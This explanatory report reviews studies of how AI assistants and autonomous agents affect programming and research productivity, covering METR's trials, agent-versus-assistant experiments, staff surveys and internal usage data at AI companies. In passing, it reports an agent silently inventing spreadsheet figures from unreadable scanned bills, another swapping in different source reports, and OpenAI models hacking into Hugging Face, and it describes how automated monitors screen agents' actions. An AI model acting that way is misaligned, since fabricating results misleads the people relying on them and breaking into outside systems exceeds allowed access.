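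By the second trial, more developers were using tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work alone for longer. But the models had also improved and the developers had more practice, so comparing the trials can't isolate the effect of longer runs.

The tasks in the first trial were also mostly too short for long runs, because METR had asked for work that would take no more than two hours. Participants mostly did one task at a time, so they had little chance to gain from running several agents at once, as in the earlier example. Counting the work finished in a week, as the Copilot experiments did, would capture that gain, but someone would also have to judge the value of each piece.

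How far the trials' findings apply to research depends on the kind of research. Someone maintaining a large training system she built resembles the participants in METR's first trial, and might lose time with weak tools for the same reasons. Someone writing a short script to test an idea has little old code to break and no strict reviewer to satisfy, so AI is likely to help her more with the programming. But both still have to interpret their experimental results. The trials didn't measure time spent checking conclusions, and long runs could require a lot more checking.

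The finding about people's beliefs probably carries over to research more easily. Researchers are no better placed than programmers to judge how long a project would have taken without AI, and they usually have fewer similar projects to compare it with. Their estimates of what AI adds could therefore be far too high or far too low.

METR has considered several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Setting the tasks in advance would stop participants from withholding them. METR could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks, which would remove some of the selection by task but make refusals a bigger problem and the estimates less precise. By late 2026, it did not appear to have published results from any of these designs.

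None of them would compare free use of AI with interactive use only, as the ideal experiment would. A trial that randomly assigned each developer to one of the two each week might also be easier to recruit for, because nobody would have to give up AI. Developers who are keen on running many agents might still refuse the restricted weeks, but they would be giving up much less than METR asked them to.

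## What changes when people move from step-by-step assistants to agents?

METR's trials compared AI with no AI, while a handful of other studies compare one form of AI help with another. People who use an agent that can edit files and run code tend to finish more tasks and spend less of their own time on each. There is much less evidence that they gain by letting the agent work alone for longer.

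### The same people with an assistant and an agent

*Code with Me or for Me* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest comparison. The participants were 20 students, most with at least three years of professional programming experience. All used GitHub Copilot every week, and none had used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes on a task with Copilot and 40 minutes on a similar task with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order. Copilot suggested code and answered questions, but the students generally had to run the code themselves. OpenHands could search the project, change files, run the code and react to errors before handing the work back. The students could then inspect the work and send further instructions.

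Some students had to collect and analyse data from the web, for example by building a table of at least 50 home sales in a Hawaiian town. Others fixed a bug in an established software package or added a feature to one. For the data and bug-fixing tasks, Chen and colleagues chose problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone in an earlier evaluation.

The students solved 12 of 20 tasks correctly (60%) with OpenHands and 5 of 20 (25%) with Copilot. The success rate more than doubled, a gain of 35 percentage points that Chen and colleagues mistakenly call a 35% increase. Each rate has a standard error of about 10 points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. For correct solutions, students spent an average of 12.5 minutes with OpenHands and 25.1 with Copilot.

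That halving depends on how Chen and colleagues counted time. They counted the whole session with Copilot, but with OpenHands they counted only the time when the agent was stopped and the student was reading its output and writing the next message. Including the agent's working time raises the OpenHands average to 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than with Copilot. An agent user therefore saves time on a successful task only if she has something else to do while the agent works. The students in this study had no other task, and one complained of just sitting there.

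The times also exclude failed attempts. If everyone who failed had used the full 40 minutes, the group would have spent 145 minutes per correct solution with Copilot and 55 with OpenHands, including the time the agent was working. On that assumption, the higher success rate matters more than the time saved on each success.

Much of the gain seems to have come from letting the AI run code. With Copilot, the students spent a lot of time installing the right software before they could test anything; one spent about eight minutes on it. They rarely had to mention installation to OpenHands, which also did much of the debugging. Most of this benefit would probably remain under a rule requiring short, supervised runs, because an agent could still do these jobs before stopping for review.

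The students also supervised OpenHands closely. Their time made up nearly half of the 27.9 minutes, and the agent worked for only about 15 minutes. The experiment therefore compares two levels of autonomy under supervision, and it can't show what would have happened if the students had left the agent alone for a day.

The design deals fairly well with other possible explanations. OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students could choose that model or similar ones in Copilot, so a better model probably explains little of the difference. The same students used both tools, which removes most of the self-selection, and their experience with Copilot should, if anything, have favoured Copilot. The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation for this question. Chen and colleagues picked problems that the agent had failed to solve alone, which left out the work on which an unattended run would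 save the most time.

The students found OpenHands less mentally demanding and felt able to do things they couldn't do before, but overall they preferred to keep using Copilot. A small majority (55%) thought they understood Copilot's output better, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and nobody tested what the students actually understood. Their comments do suggest that some had trouble following what the agent did. One had to ask it whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another had not expected it to create ten files of more than a thousand lines each.

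Poor understanding probably does more harm in research, where passing a set of tests is seldom enough. Someone analysing home sales can't tell what the average price refers to unless she knows which sales the agent left out.

### Delegating one step or the whole task

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) report a seemingly opposite result. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks such as matching invoices, analysing stock prices and designing a logo, and let them use any tools they liked. Those who used AI for a particular step worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI, while those who relied on AI for the whole task worked 17.7% slower. Checking and correcting the AI's drafts took much of the extra time.

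These figures come from very few people. About a quarter of the freelancers used AI, and a quarter of those used it for the whole task, so roughly nine people used it for part of the task and three for all of it. They chose their own methods and AI tools, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the less skilled workers were more likely to hand over everything, so the three slow freelancers might have been slow without AI too. The result is a reason to take the time spent checking AI's work seriously, but it can't show how much time checking adds or whether a better model would eliminate it.

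The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues measured elapsed time, and by that measure the students' successful tasks also took slightly longer with the agent. In both studies, people who handed over more of the work spent more time reviewing and less time making things.

Wang and colleagues also gave the 16 tasks to agents with no human help. On the tasks that both agents and people completed, the agents needed 88% less time. But their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and some of the failures were hard to see. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble reading the company reports it had received and used different ones from the web. A reviewer would have to check the spreadsheet against the bills to discover the made-up numbers, so a quick review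 of the finished result is much less safe.

A little human help could rescue a failed run. In one demonstration, an agent got stuck looking for the right data files. After a person found them, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than the person working alone. The agent could do most of the task, but without help it would have produced nothing useful.

### Software projects that adopted agents

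*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied ordinary work over several months in open-source projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It counted a project as adopting agents in the month of its first agent-written pull request, and compared what happened afterwards with what happened in similar projects that had not adopted agents.

The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the comparison projects to estimate what the adopters would have done without agents. For example, suppose a project goes from 100 commits (saved sets of code changes) a month to 150 after it adopts an agent, while similar projects go from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is a 36% increase (150/110). This assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend if neither had adopted agents.

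Agarwal and colleagues separated projects into two groups: 117 that had used an AI code editor, such as Cursor or Copilot, before their first agent-written pull request, and 401 that showed no visible sign of having done so. They matched each group with comparison projects that had the same history of AI editor use. The brackets below give 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

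| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
| Lines of code added | +77% (+44% to +116%) | −6% (−35% to +36%) |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% (+7% to +29%) | +19% (−5% to +49%) |
| Complexity of the code | +35% (+20% to +51%) | +43% (+14% to +79%) |

The right-hand column is more relevant here because its projects already had interactive AI. Adding agents raised their commits by only 3% on average, though the interval includes gains large enough to be useful. Their code also became more complex, and therefore harder to change later, which matters most for code that a research group keeps for years.

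These projects did speed up at first, with 16% to 28% more commits in the first three months. By the sixth month after adoption, they were making about 35% fewer commits than expected. Because the data end in November, the six-month figure can only include projects that adopted agents by May 2025. It may not hold for later adopters with better models.

The comparison projects with AI editors also had access to newer models, which should remove part of the effect of better models. Self-selection is harder to correct for, because a project may start using agents just when its developers are planning a burst of work. Agarwal and colleagues also included only adopters with at least ten agent-written pull requests, which leaves out projects that tried an agent and quickly gave up. Both problems would make agents look more productive than they are. The researchers also didn't assign the tasks,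 so the agents may have received mostly easy ones.

We also can't be sure that having an AI editor made the gains smaller. The projects that had used one were more popular, with a median of 423 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) compared with 68, and maintainers of busier projects may have less time to review an agent's changes. Some projects may already have used the agents built into their editors, in which case their measured adoption dates would be too late. The code in these projects was already unusually complex two months before adoption, so agents can't be responsible for all of the difference.

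A 2025 study by Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, found a larger effect. According to Oskar Schulz, writing for Cursor, companies merged 39% more pull requests after the editor's agent became its default mode. The study covers tens of thousands of users. METR cites it as an example of the detailed usage data that could supplement its trials.

The company that makes the editor chose when to change the default, which reduces one kind of self-selection. But users could still decide how much to use the agent and for which tasks. If a better model arrived at about the same time, the 39% would also include its effect, unless the comparison companies had access to it too. The summary of the result used here comes from people who sell the product, and a merged pull request shows only that someone accepted the code.

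A summary of Sarkar's study, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents*, reports that experienced developers were more likely to plan with the agent before asking it to write code, and that people who planned first accepted more of its output. In the earlier trials, less experienced developers seemed to gain more from Copilot's code completion, perhaps because completion requires less skill at describing a task in advance. Long agent runs would require more of that skill, since the user has fewer chances to correct a bad description.

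### How much do autonomous agents add to interactive ones?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) has the most direct estimate. It follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers and combines their activity with records of which AI tools they used. Code completion raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

Each percentage is measured from work without AI, so the 40% for autonomous agents is not the increase for someone who already uses the other tools. Someone who would have made 100 commits without AI makes 140 with completion, 240 once she also has interactive agents, and 280 once she also has autonomous ones. Interactive agents therefore increase her commits by about 71%, from 140 to 240, and autonomous agents increase them by about 17%, from 240 to 280. Taking away only the autonomous agents would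 reduce her commits by about 14%.

This is close to the comparison between a researcher who may use both methods and one limited to interactive use, at least for coding activity. It is also consistent with the result for projects that already had AI editors, where the interval for the change in commits was −14% to +23%. One study counts a developer's commits and the other counts a whole project's, so their results need not match exactly.

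The 17% could still be too high or too low an estimate of what autonomy adds. The study matches adopters with similar developers who had not adopted the tools, but adopters chose when to start and may have been more ambitious or had more suitable work. Autonomous agents also appeared later than interactive ones, so part of the increase may come from better models. On the other hand, people were still learning to use the agents, and the estimate might rise as they get better at delegating.

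Commits are also an early stage of production, and the effects in the study were much smaller at later stages. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers did not estimate the effect of autonomous agents on software releases, because those agents can't release software directly. A researcher who made 17% more changes to her code would not necessarily answer 17% more research questions, and could easily run more experiments than she has time to interpret.

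### Conversation and single requests

In the January report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared how people used its Claude models through its chat service and through customers' own software, across many kinds of work. It sampled a million chat conversations and a million records of requests sent by the software, all from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the AI had succeeded.

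For requests from customers' software, the success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat, it fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, and a straight line through the data would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that a conversation breaks a hard task into smaller ones and lets the user correct mistakes along the way, which is how checkpoints are supposed to help.

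But each record from customers' software contains one request and one answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, rather than a long autonomous run. If an agent made fifty requests during a run, they could appear as fifty separate records, and Claude might judge many of them unsuccessful because the task was still unfinished. Anthropic also rated the AI as having less freedom to make decisions in these records than in chat. Its report gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which needs no conversation but also leaves the AI very little to decide.

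So the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours is mostly evidence about the benefit of being able to reply to the AI, and even that benefit is uncertain. The chat tasks were longer on average (3.1 hours of human work compared with 1.7), so shorter tasks don't explain why chat succeeded more often. But the chat tasks also included more coursework and less programming. Customers may be happy to automate a task that fails half the time if failures are easy to detect, while chat users may avoid asking for anything they expect to fail. Anthropic also didn't hold the model constant when it compared the two services, and some customers may have used a cheaper model.

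The mix of tasks and users also keeps changing. In its next report, from March, Anthropic (2026) found that programming was still moving from chat to automated use. People who had used Claude for longer brought it more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed. A later comparison could therefore show very different task lengths even if neither way of working had improved.

### When the model changes too

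Two experiments with robot dogs show how easily progress in models can be mistaken for a benefit of autonomy. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program the robots to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude completed its tasks in about half the time the other team took. Claude Opus 4.1, the model available then, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck at the first stage, connecting to the robot.

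Anthropic tried again less than a year later with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human help. On the tasks the original participants had completed, the new model was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team.

The assisted team used an older model than Opus 4.7, so comparing the team's time with Opus 4.7's can't show whether people were holding the AI back. The older model had needed people to achieve anything at all, and a team using Opus 4.7 might also have been many times faster than the first team. To find out what Opus 4.7 gained from working alone, Anthropic would have needed to give it to a human team as well.

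## What do surveys and the laboratories' own records show?

The trials and comparisons so far mostly covered programmers outside the AI companies. Surveys and company records cover newer models and include people who build and study AI systems, the group that the safety proposal would restrict. But most of the figures are people's guesses about how they would have managed without AI, or an AI company's measurements of its own staff using its own product.

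### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median reported speed uplift was 3x, and the median reported value uplift was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how METR worded the question.

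METR asked respondents three questions about the value of their work. The first was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI, and METR designed it so that the answer should be roughly the inverse of the first. Someone whose work is worth twice as much with AI should therefore answer about two months, two copies and one half.

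People's answers were less consistent than that. A clear gap between the answers about months and those about fractions surprised METR. It had also expected people to name more copies than months, because dividing one person's work among several is inefficient, but the answers did not clearly show this. The highest of the three medians is about 40% above the lowest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, autonomous agents added about 17% to the commits of developers who already had interactive agents. A survey whose results vary this much with the wording could easily miss a 17% difference.

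METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures because of task substitution, and was surprised that the gap was not larger.

METR also asked people to answer one of the value questions for other dates. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. March 2025 falls within the period of METR's first trial, in which developers believed AI was giving them a similar gain while it was slowing them down. The trial is a reason to doubt that the survey respondents remember early 2025 accurately, but it involved different people, so it doesn't show how far to correct their answers.

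Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. Half of all participants regularly used Claude Code, and on average participants had used coding agents for seven months. Those who used AI more, had used it for longer or worked at startups reported larger gains. If such people were more likely to answer, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

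METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that knowing about the earlier trial made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

METR also checked the highest answers, which came from seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more, whose claims did not fit its sense of what agents could do, and had too little information about another two. The last person seemed to have agents doing an impressive quantity of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value.

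METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was worth 29% of their monthly salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and some people offered more than their entire pay. Employees also have little reason to pay for tools that mainly benefit their employer. METR suggests a more realistic version in which some participants would actually lose access for a month.

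None of the value questions separated interactive use from autonomous runs. A future survey could ask how many months last month's work would have taken with only interactive AI. Respondents might find that easier to answer than a question about having no AI, since many still work interactively for part of the day.

METR also points out that adding up individual gains leaves out research that AI systems do on their own, and any changes in how a company organises its work. If a laboratory starts long autonomous runs centrally and nobody counts the results as their own, a survey of individuals could miss part of what those runs add.

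### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. The most capable models available at the time of the survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

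In the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked people how Claude affected their productivity. They could answer that they got less done, that nothing much had changed, or that they got more done in the same time. Those who reported a gain gave its size in bands of 20 percentage points, with a top band for anything over 100%. These answers describe the amount of work people did, which can rise faster than its value. The average also depends on the number used to represent each band, especially the top one, which 14% of people chose.

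Another question asked respondents what percentage of their work they could "fully delegate" to Claude. More than half chose the lowest band, 0–20%, which includes both people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate a fifth of their work. Anthropic adds that some respondents may have understood full delegation to mean no checking, and others to mean light checking.

Even so, the two answers together suggest that much of the gain people perceived came from work they still supervised. Suppose someone hands over a fifth of her work and spends no time on it. She can then spend all her time on the other four fifths, so she produces 25% more than she could alone (1/0.8 = 1.25). The average reported gain was twice as large. Unless most of the gains went to people who could delegate more, at least half of the improvement must have come from something other than full delegation.

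In the interviews, people said they delegated tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or not very important, and kept most decisions about design and strategy. By the earlier break-even calculation, the tasks they delegated are the kind that suit an autonomous run. One person said Claude was excellent wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Another often did tasks himself because Claude didn't know how his team's code worked and explaining it would have taken too long.

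The team that carries out the first stage of Claude's training used more than half of its Claude Code sessions to build new features, and much of this involved running extra experiments. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to explore different approaches to a problem. Long runs could make that kind of search much less work, but someone still has to decide which results to believe.

The sample probably favours enthusiasts. Anthropic recruited 68 people through posts on its internal Slack and another 64 by contacting 207 employees directly. The questionnaire began by asking for their names, so they were not anonymous when giving their employer opinions of its main product. Anthropic notes that this may have inflated their answers.

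It also reports that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after adopting Claude Code, and describes this as roughly consistent with the survey. But a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed over the same period.

Anthropic has since run smaller or quicker polls for its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. According to METR, Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people each for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and polled 130 on Slack for Claude Mythos Preview. METR describes Anthropic's earlier surveys as focused on speed, and guesses that respondents think of how long everything they now do would have taken without AI, including work that would not have been worth doing without it.

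Plotting these surveys as one rising line would be a mistake. In a group of 16, one person who answers 10 instead of 2 raises the average by half a point. The 2025 questionnaire put threefold and tenfold gains in the same top band, so a later poll that accepted any number could show a higher average even if nothing had changed. The respondents and the models also differed between polls. And as people get used to working with AI, they find it harder to imagine a month without it.

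METR raised the problem with Anthropic in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The review cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thinks Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

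### How much autonomy do people give to agents?

Usage records avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on memory. Anthropic used 200,000 transcripts to compare its employees' Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. On average, the longest chain of actions Claude took in a session without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2 actions. The average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though Claude rated the later tasks as more complex.

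*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the study of Claude Code described earlier, reports that human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures can't be read as a continuation of the earlier comparison, which ends with 4.1 messages in August. This one begins with 5.4 interventions in the same month, so the two must measure different things.

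Better models could explain both the higher success rate and the drop in interventions, so the figures do not show that intervening less improved results. The success rate also depends on Claude's judgments of whether each task had succeeded.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest turns in Claude Code grew longer gradually. If ability had been the only limit, turn length should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic also points out that METR estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while even the longest turns lasted less than an hour. That comparison is loose, because a time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs.

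But people may also keep turns short because longer ones would not help. Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped and why people interrupted it. When Claude stopped, it was offering the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asking about a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

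An agent that could not stop in these cases would have had to guess. Many of the stops therefore already work as checkpoints, and a rule requiring human review at those points would add little delay. The rule would slow the work considerably if it forced the agent to stop when it had nothing to ask, especially if nobody was available to restart it.

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because it expects this to slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It prefers to ensure that people can follow what an agent is doing and intervene. But in customers' own software, human involvement was less common on harder tasks. Anthropic found some sign of it in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and considers both figures upper limits.

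Anthropic thinks the move away from approving each step may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, as it does in much research.

### The work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale of automation levels, from AL0 to AL5, that the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The definitions below follow Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the share at AL3 is the total at AL3 or above (more than 90%) minus the 26% at AL4.

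| Level | What the AI does | Share of work in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From nothing at AL0 up to less than AL3 | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Everything from identifying a problem to deploying a solution, with no person involved | none |

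The share at AL4 was under 1% in February. Work at AL3 is similar to interactive use, and AL4 is the closest level in the index to an autonomous run. But supervision at AL4 could mean checking the work every ten minutes or only reading the final result, so the 26% may include a good deal of work with checkpoints.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and had its own models rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Written records may also leave out human effort. For example, a researcher might tell her team that Claude ran the experiment overnight but not mention the hour she spent the next morning finding out why half the results were missing.

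Any single percentage for a whole company also depends on which tasks are included and how much weight each kind receives. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each. Epoch AI compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it is a share of the work and not an uplift. A rough calculation with invented speeds shows how different the two can be. Assume that the shares refer to the time the work would have taken people without AI. Assume also that AI makes people twice as fast at AL3 and ten times as fast at AL4, and makes no difference to the remaining 10%. Work that once took 100 hours then takes

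64/2 + 26/10 + 10 = 44.6 hours,

which is a speed uplift of 2.2. If Anthropic limited the AL4 work to close human direction, that work would also be only twice as fast. The total would rise to 55 hours, the uplift would fall to 1.8, and staff would complete 19% less in the same time. Even if the AL4 work took no human time at all, the limit would cost 24%.

The loss would be larger if AI gave people less help at AL3, or if some AL4 work could not be done in short steps. It would be smaller if much of the AL4 work would not have been worth doing without AI. The share of such work could also keep growing without replacing anything people used to do.

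Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Monitoring was mostly automatic. One system checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people saw about 50. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so they would probably miss a faulty analysis, and whoever asked for the work would still have to catch it.

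Anthropic's figures on computing power suggest that a limit applied equally to all teams could slow safety research more than other research, as Carlsmith warned. During one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research. If that week was typical, safety work at Anthropic relies more heavily on AI-driven research than other work does. However, Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research needs more human time than computing.

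### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

The details suggest that the system needs a fair amount of help. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Even if the agents had succeeded at every task of that length, they would have completed fewer than half without help.

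METR counts only unaided successes when it estimates a time horizon. If OpenAI also measures task length by the time a person would need, its agents' 50% horizon on this work is probably no more than eight hours, and their 80% horizon is shorter. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, though, because a person can step in to save time even when the agent would eventually have succeeded.

Outsiders disagree about what OpenAI's figures mean. Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) finds no clear improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. He had already argued from company data that time horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's. If he is right, the announcement reflects a modest definition of an intern more than a sudden gain in ability. But the agents could become more useful even with a flat success rate, because researchers may give them harder tasks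 as they improve, or may need less time for each intervention.

The interventions are more informative than the label for the comparison with interactive use. Over half of the successes combined autonomous work with human help. A researcher who had left the agent alone until the end might have lost many of them, though fewer if she could have repaired the results afterwards.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar limit. It claims Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. Once the researcher from the opening example had specified the comparison, she could therefore leave an agent to test whether the order of the training texts matters. She would have more reason to stay involved in deciding whether the question was worth asking and what to try after a disappointing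 result.

### Has research itself become faster?

Anthropic's code output has grown much more than its pace of research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers produced about eight times as much code as before, though the real gain in productivity was unclear. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

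METR later interviewed Anthropic staff and had about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data, up to late October. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By this measure, the company had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, and its best guess was that much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

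The two findings can both be true because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace of research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the pace a year before. If, to use invented numbers, AI made research 1.2 times as fast in 2025 and 1.8 times as fast in 2026, that alone would raise the pace by half. If better organisation and more staff raised it by another third, research would be twice as fast as the year before, but only 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR was also studying progress in the models' abilities, which does not necessarily increase in proportion to the amount of research.

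Still, METR takes the acceleration more seriously than Anthropic did in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Other researchers can't easily check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and METR's staff disagreed about some of the conclusions. The acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, where progress is easiest to measure. Anthropic may also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the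 recent pace look faster.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts many of METR's conclusions. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says AI is speeding up the company's research, but it's hard to say by how much. He also notes METR's finding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

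Neither company has published an estimate of how much slower its research would be if staff could use AI only interactively. Anthropic may be well placed to make one, since it already rates which work Claude leads and could compare similar projects at AL3 and AL4. It would need to count the human hours in both, including hours people spend on runs they later discard.

The companies' figures also leave out the disruption that incidents cause. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

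## Do faster tasks become more valuable work?

Anthropic's research has sped up much less than its code production, partly because AI doesn't affect some of a researcher's work. People also spend some of the time AI saves on less important tasks, and someone has to review its output. Long runs could strengthen these last two effects, because they reduce the human time for big tasks the most and leave the most to review.

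### The same speed-up, two answers

Suppose a researcher spends half of her eight-hour day programming and the other half reading, talking to colleagues and interpreting results. AI makes her four times as fast at programming and no faster at anything else.

One way to measure her gain starts from the day she works now. Her four hours of programming produce what would have taken 16 hours without AI, and the rest of her work would still have taken four. Her speed uplift is

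(16 + 4) / 8 = 2.5.

The other way starts from what she used to do in a day before AI. Four hours of programming now take one, the rest still takes four, and she finishes in five hours instead of eight:

8 / (1 + 4) = 1.6.

Both figures are correct, but for different sets of tasks. In general, if AI makes part of her work k times as fast and that part takes up a share s of her time, her uplift is

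- 1 − s + s·k, if s is the share of her time now
- 1 / (1 − s + s/k), if s was the share before AI.

The two results move further apart as the speed-up grows. If AI made her 100 times as fast at programming, the first formula would give 50.5 and the second 1.98. The second result can never exceed 2, because half of her old work still takes as long as before. Records of AI use tend to produce the first kind of estimate, since they contain only the tasks people chose to do with AI. In those records, a long run that takes a few minutes to start can easily show a hundredfold saving.

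In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) calls the two measures uplift on new tasks (2.5 here) and uplift on old tasks (1.6), and argues that value uplift should lie between them. Uplift on old tasks understates it because she can now shift her time towards work that has become faster. Uplift on new tasks overstates it because, with 20 hours and no AI, she would have chosen a different mix of work.

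Where value uplift falls in that range depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. METR illustrates this with an engineer whose output is worth the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. The researcher produces four times as much code and the same amount of everything else, so by the same rule her value uplift is √4 = 2. But if every experiment she codes needed a fixed amount of interpretation, she would have to cut her programming to 1.6 hours a day to keep up with the results, and her value uplift would be only 1.6.

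Cunningham and Whitfill (*Formal Uplift*, 2026) prove that value uplift lies between the other two measures if people choose tasks to get the most value from their time and doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. People would also have to know how much AI helps with each task. The developers in METR's first trial did not, and METR accepts that misjudging this could reverse the order of the measures.

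### Work that people do because it is cheap

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the time saved suggests. For example, Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app might once have taken months, so the apparent time saving was enormous. But he had built almost none before, even with earlier AI tools, which suggests that they were not worth much to him. Uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain from such work by an arbitrarily large factor.

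A task that nobody did before AI can still be valuable, though, because it may have been worth only somewhat less than the time it took. For example, a researcher might value the results of repeating an experiment on 20 more datasets as much as two weeks of her time. She wouldn't do it if it took three weeks, but if an agent can do it overnight and she can check it in an hour, she gains a great deal.

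Long autonomous runs should produce more of both kinds of new work. METR expects people to shift towards large software projects as agents become able to complete days or weeks of work alone. Developers in its second trial already reported attempting different types of tasks with agents, favouring those that agents do well.

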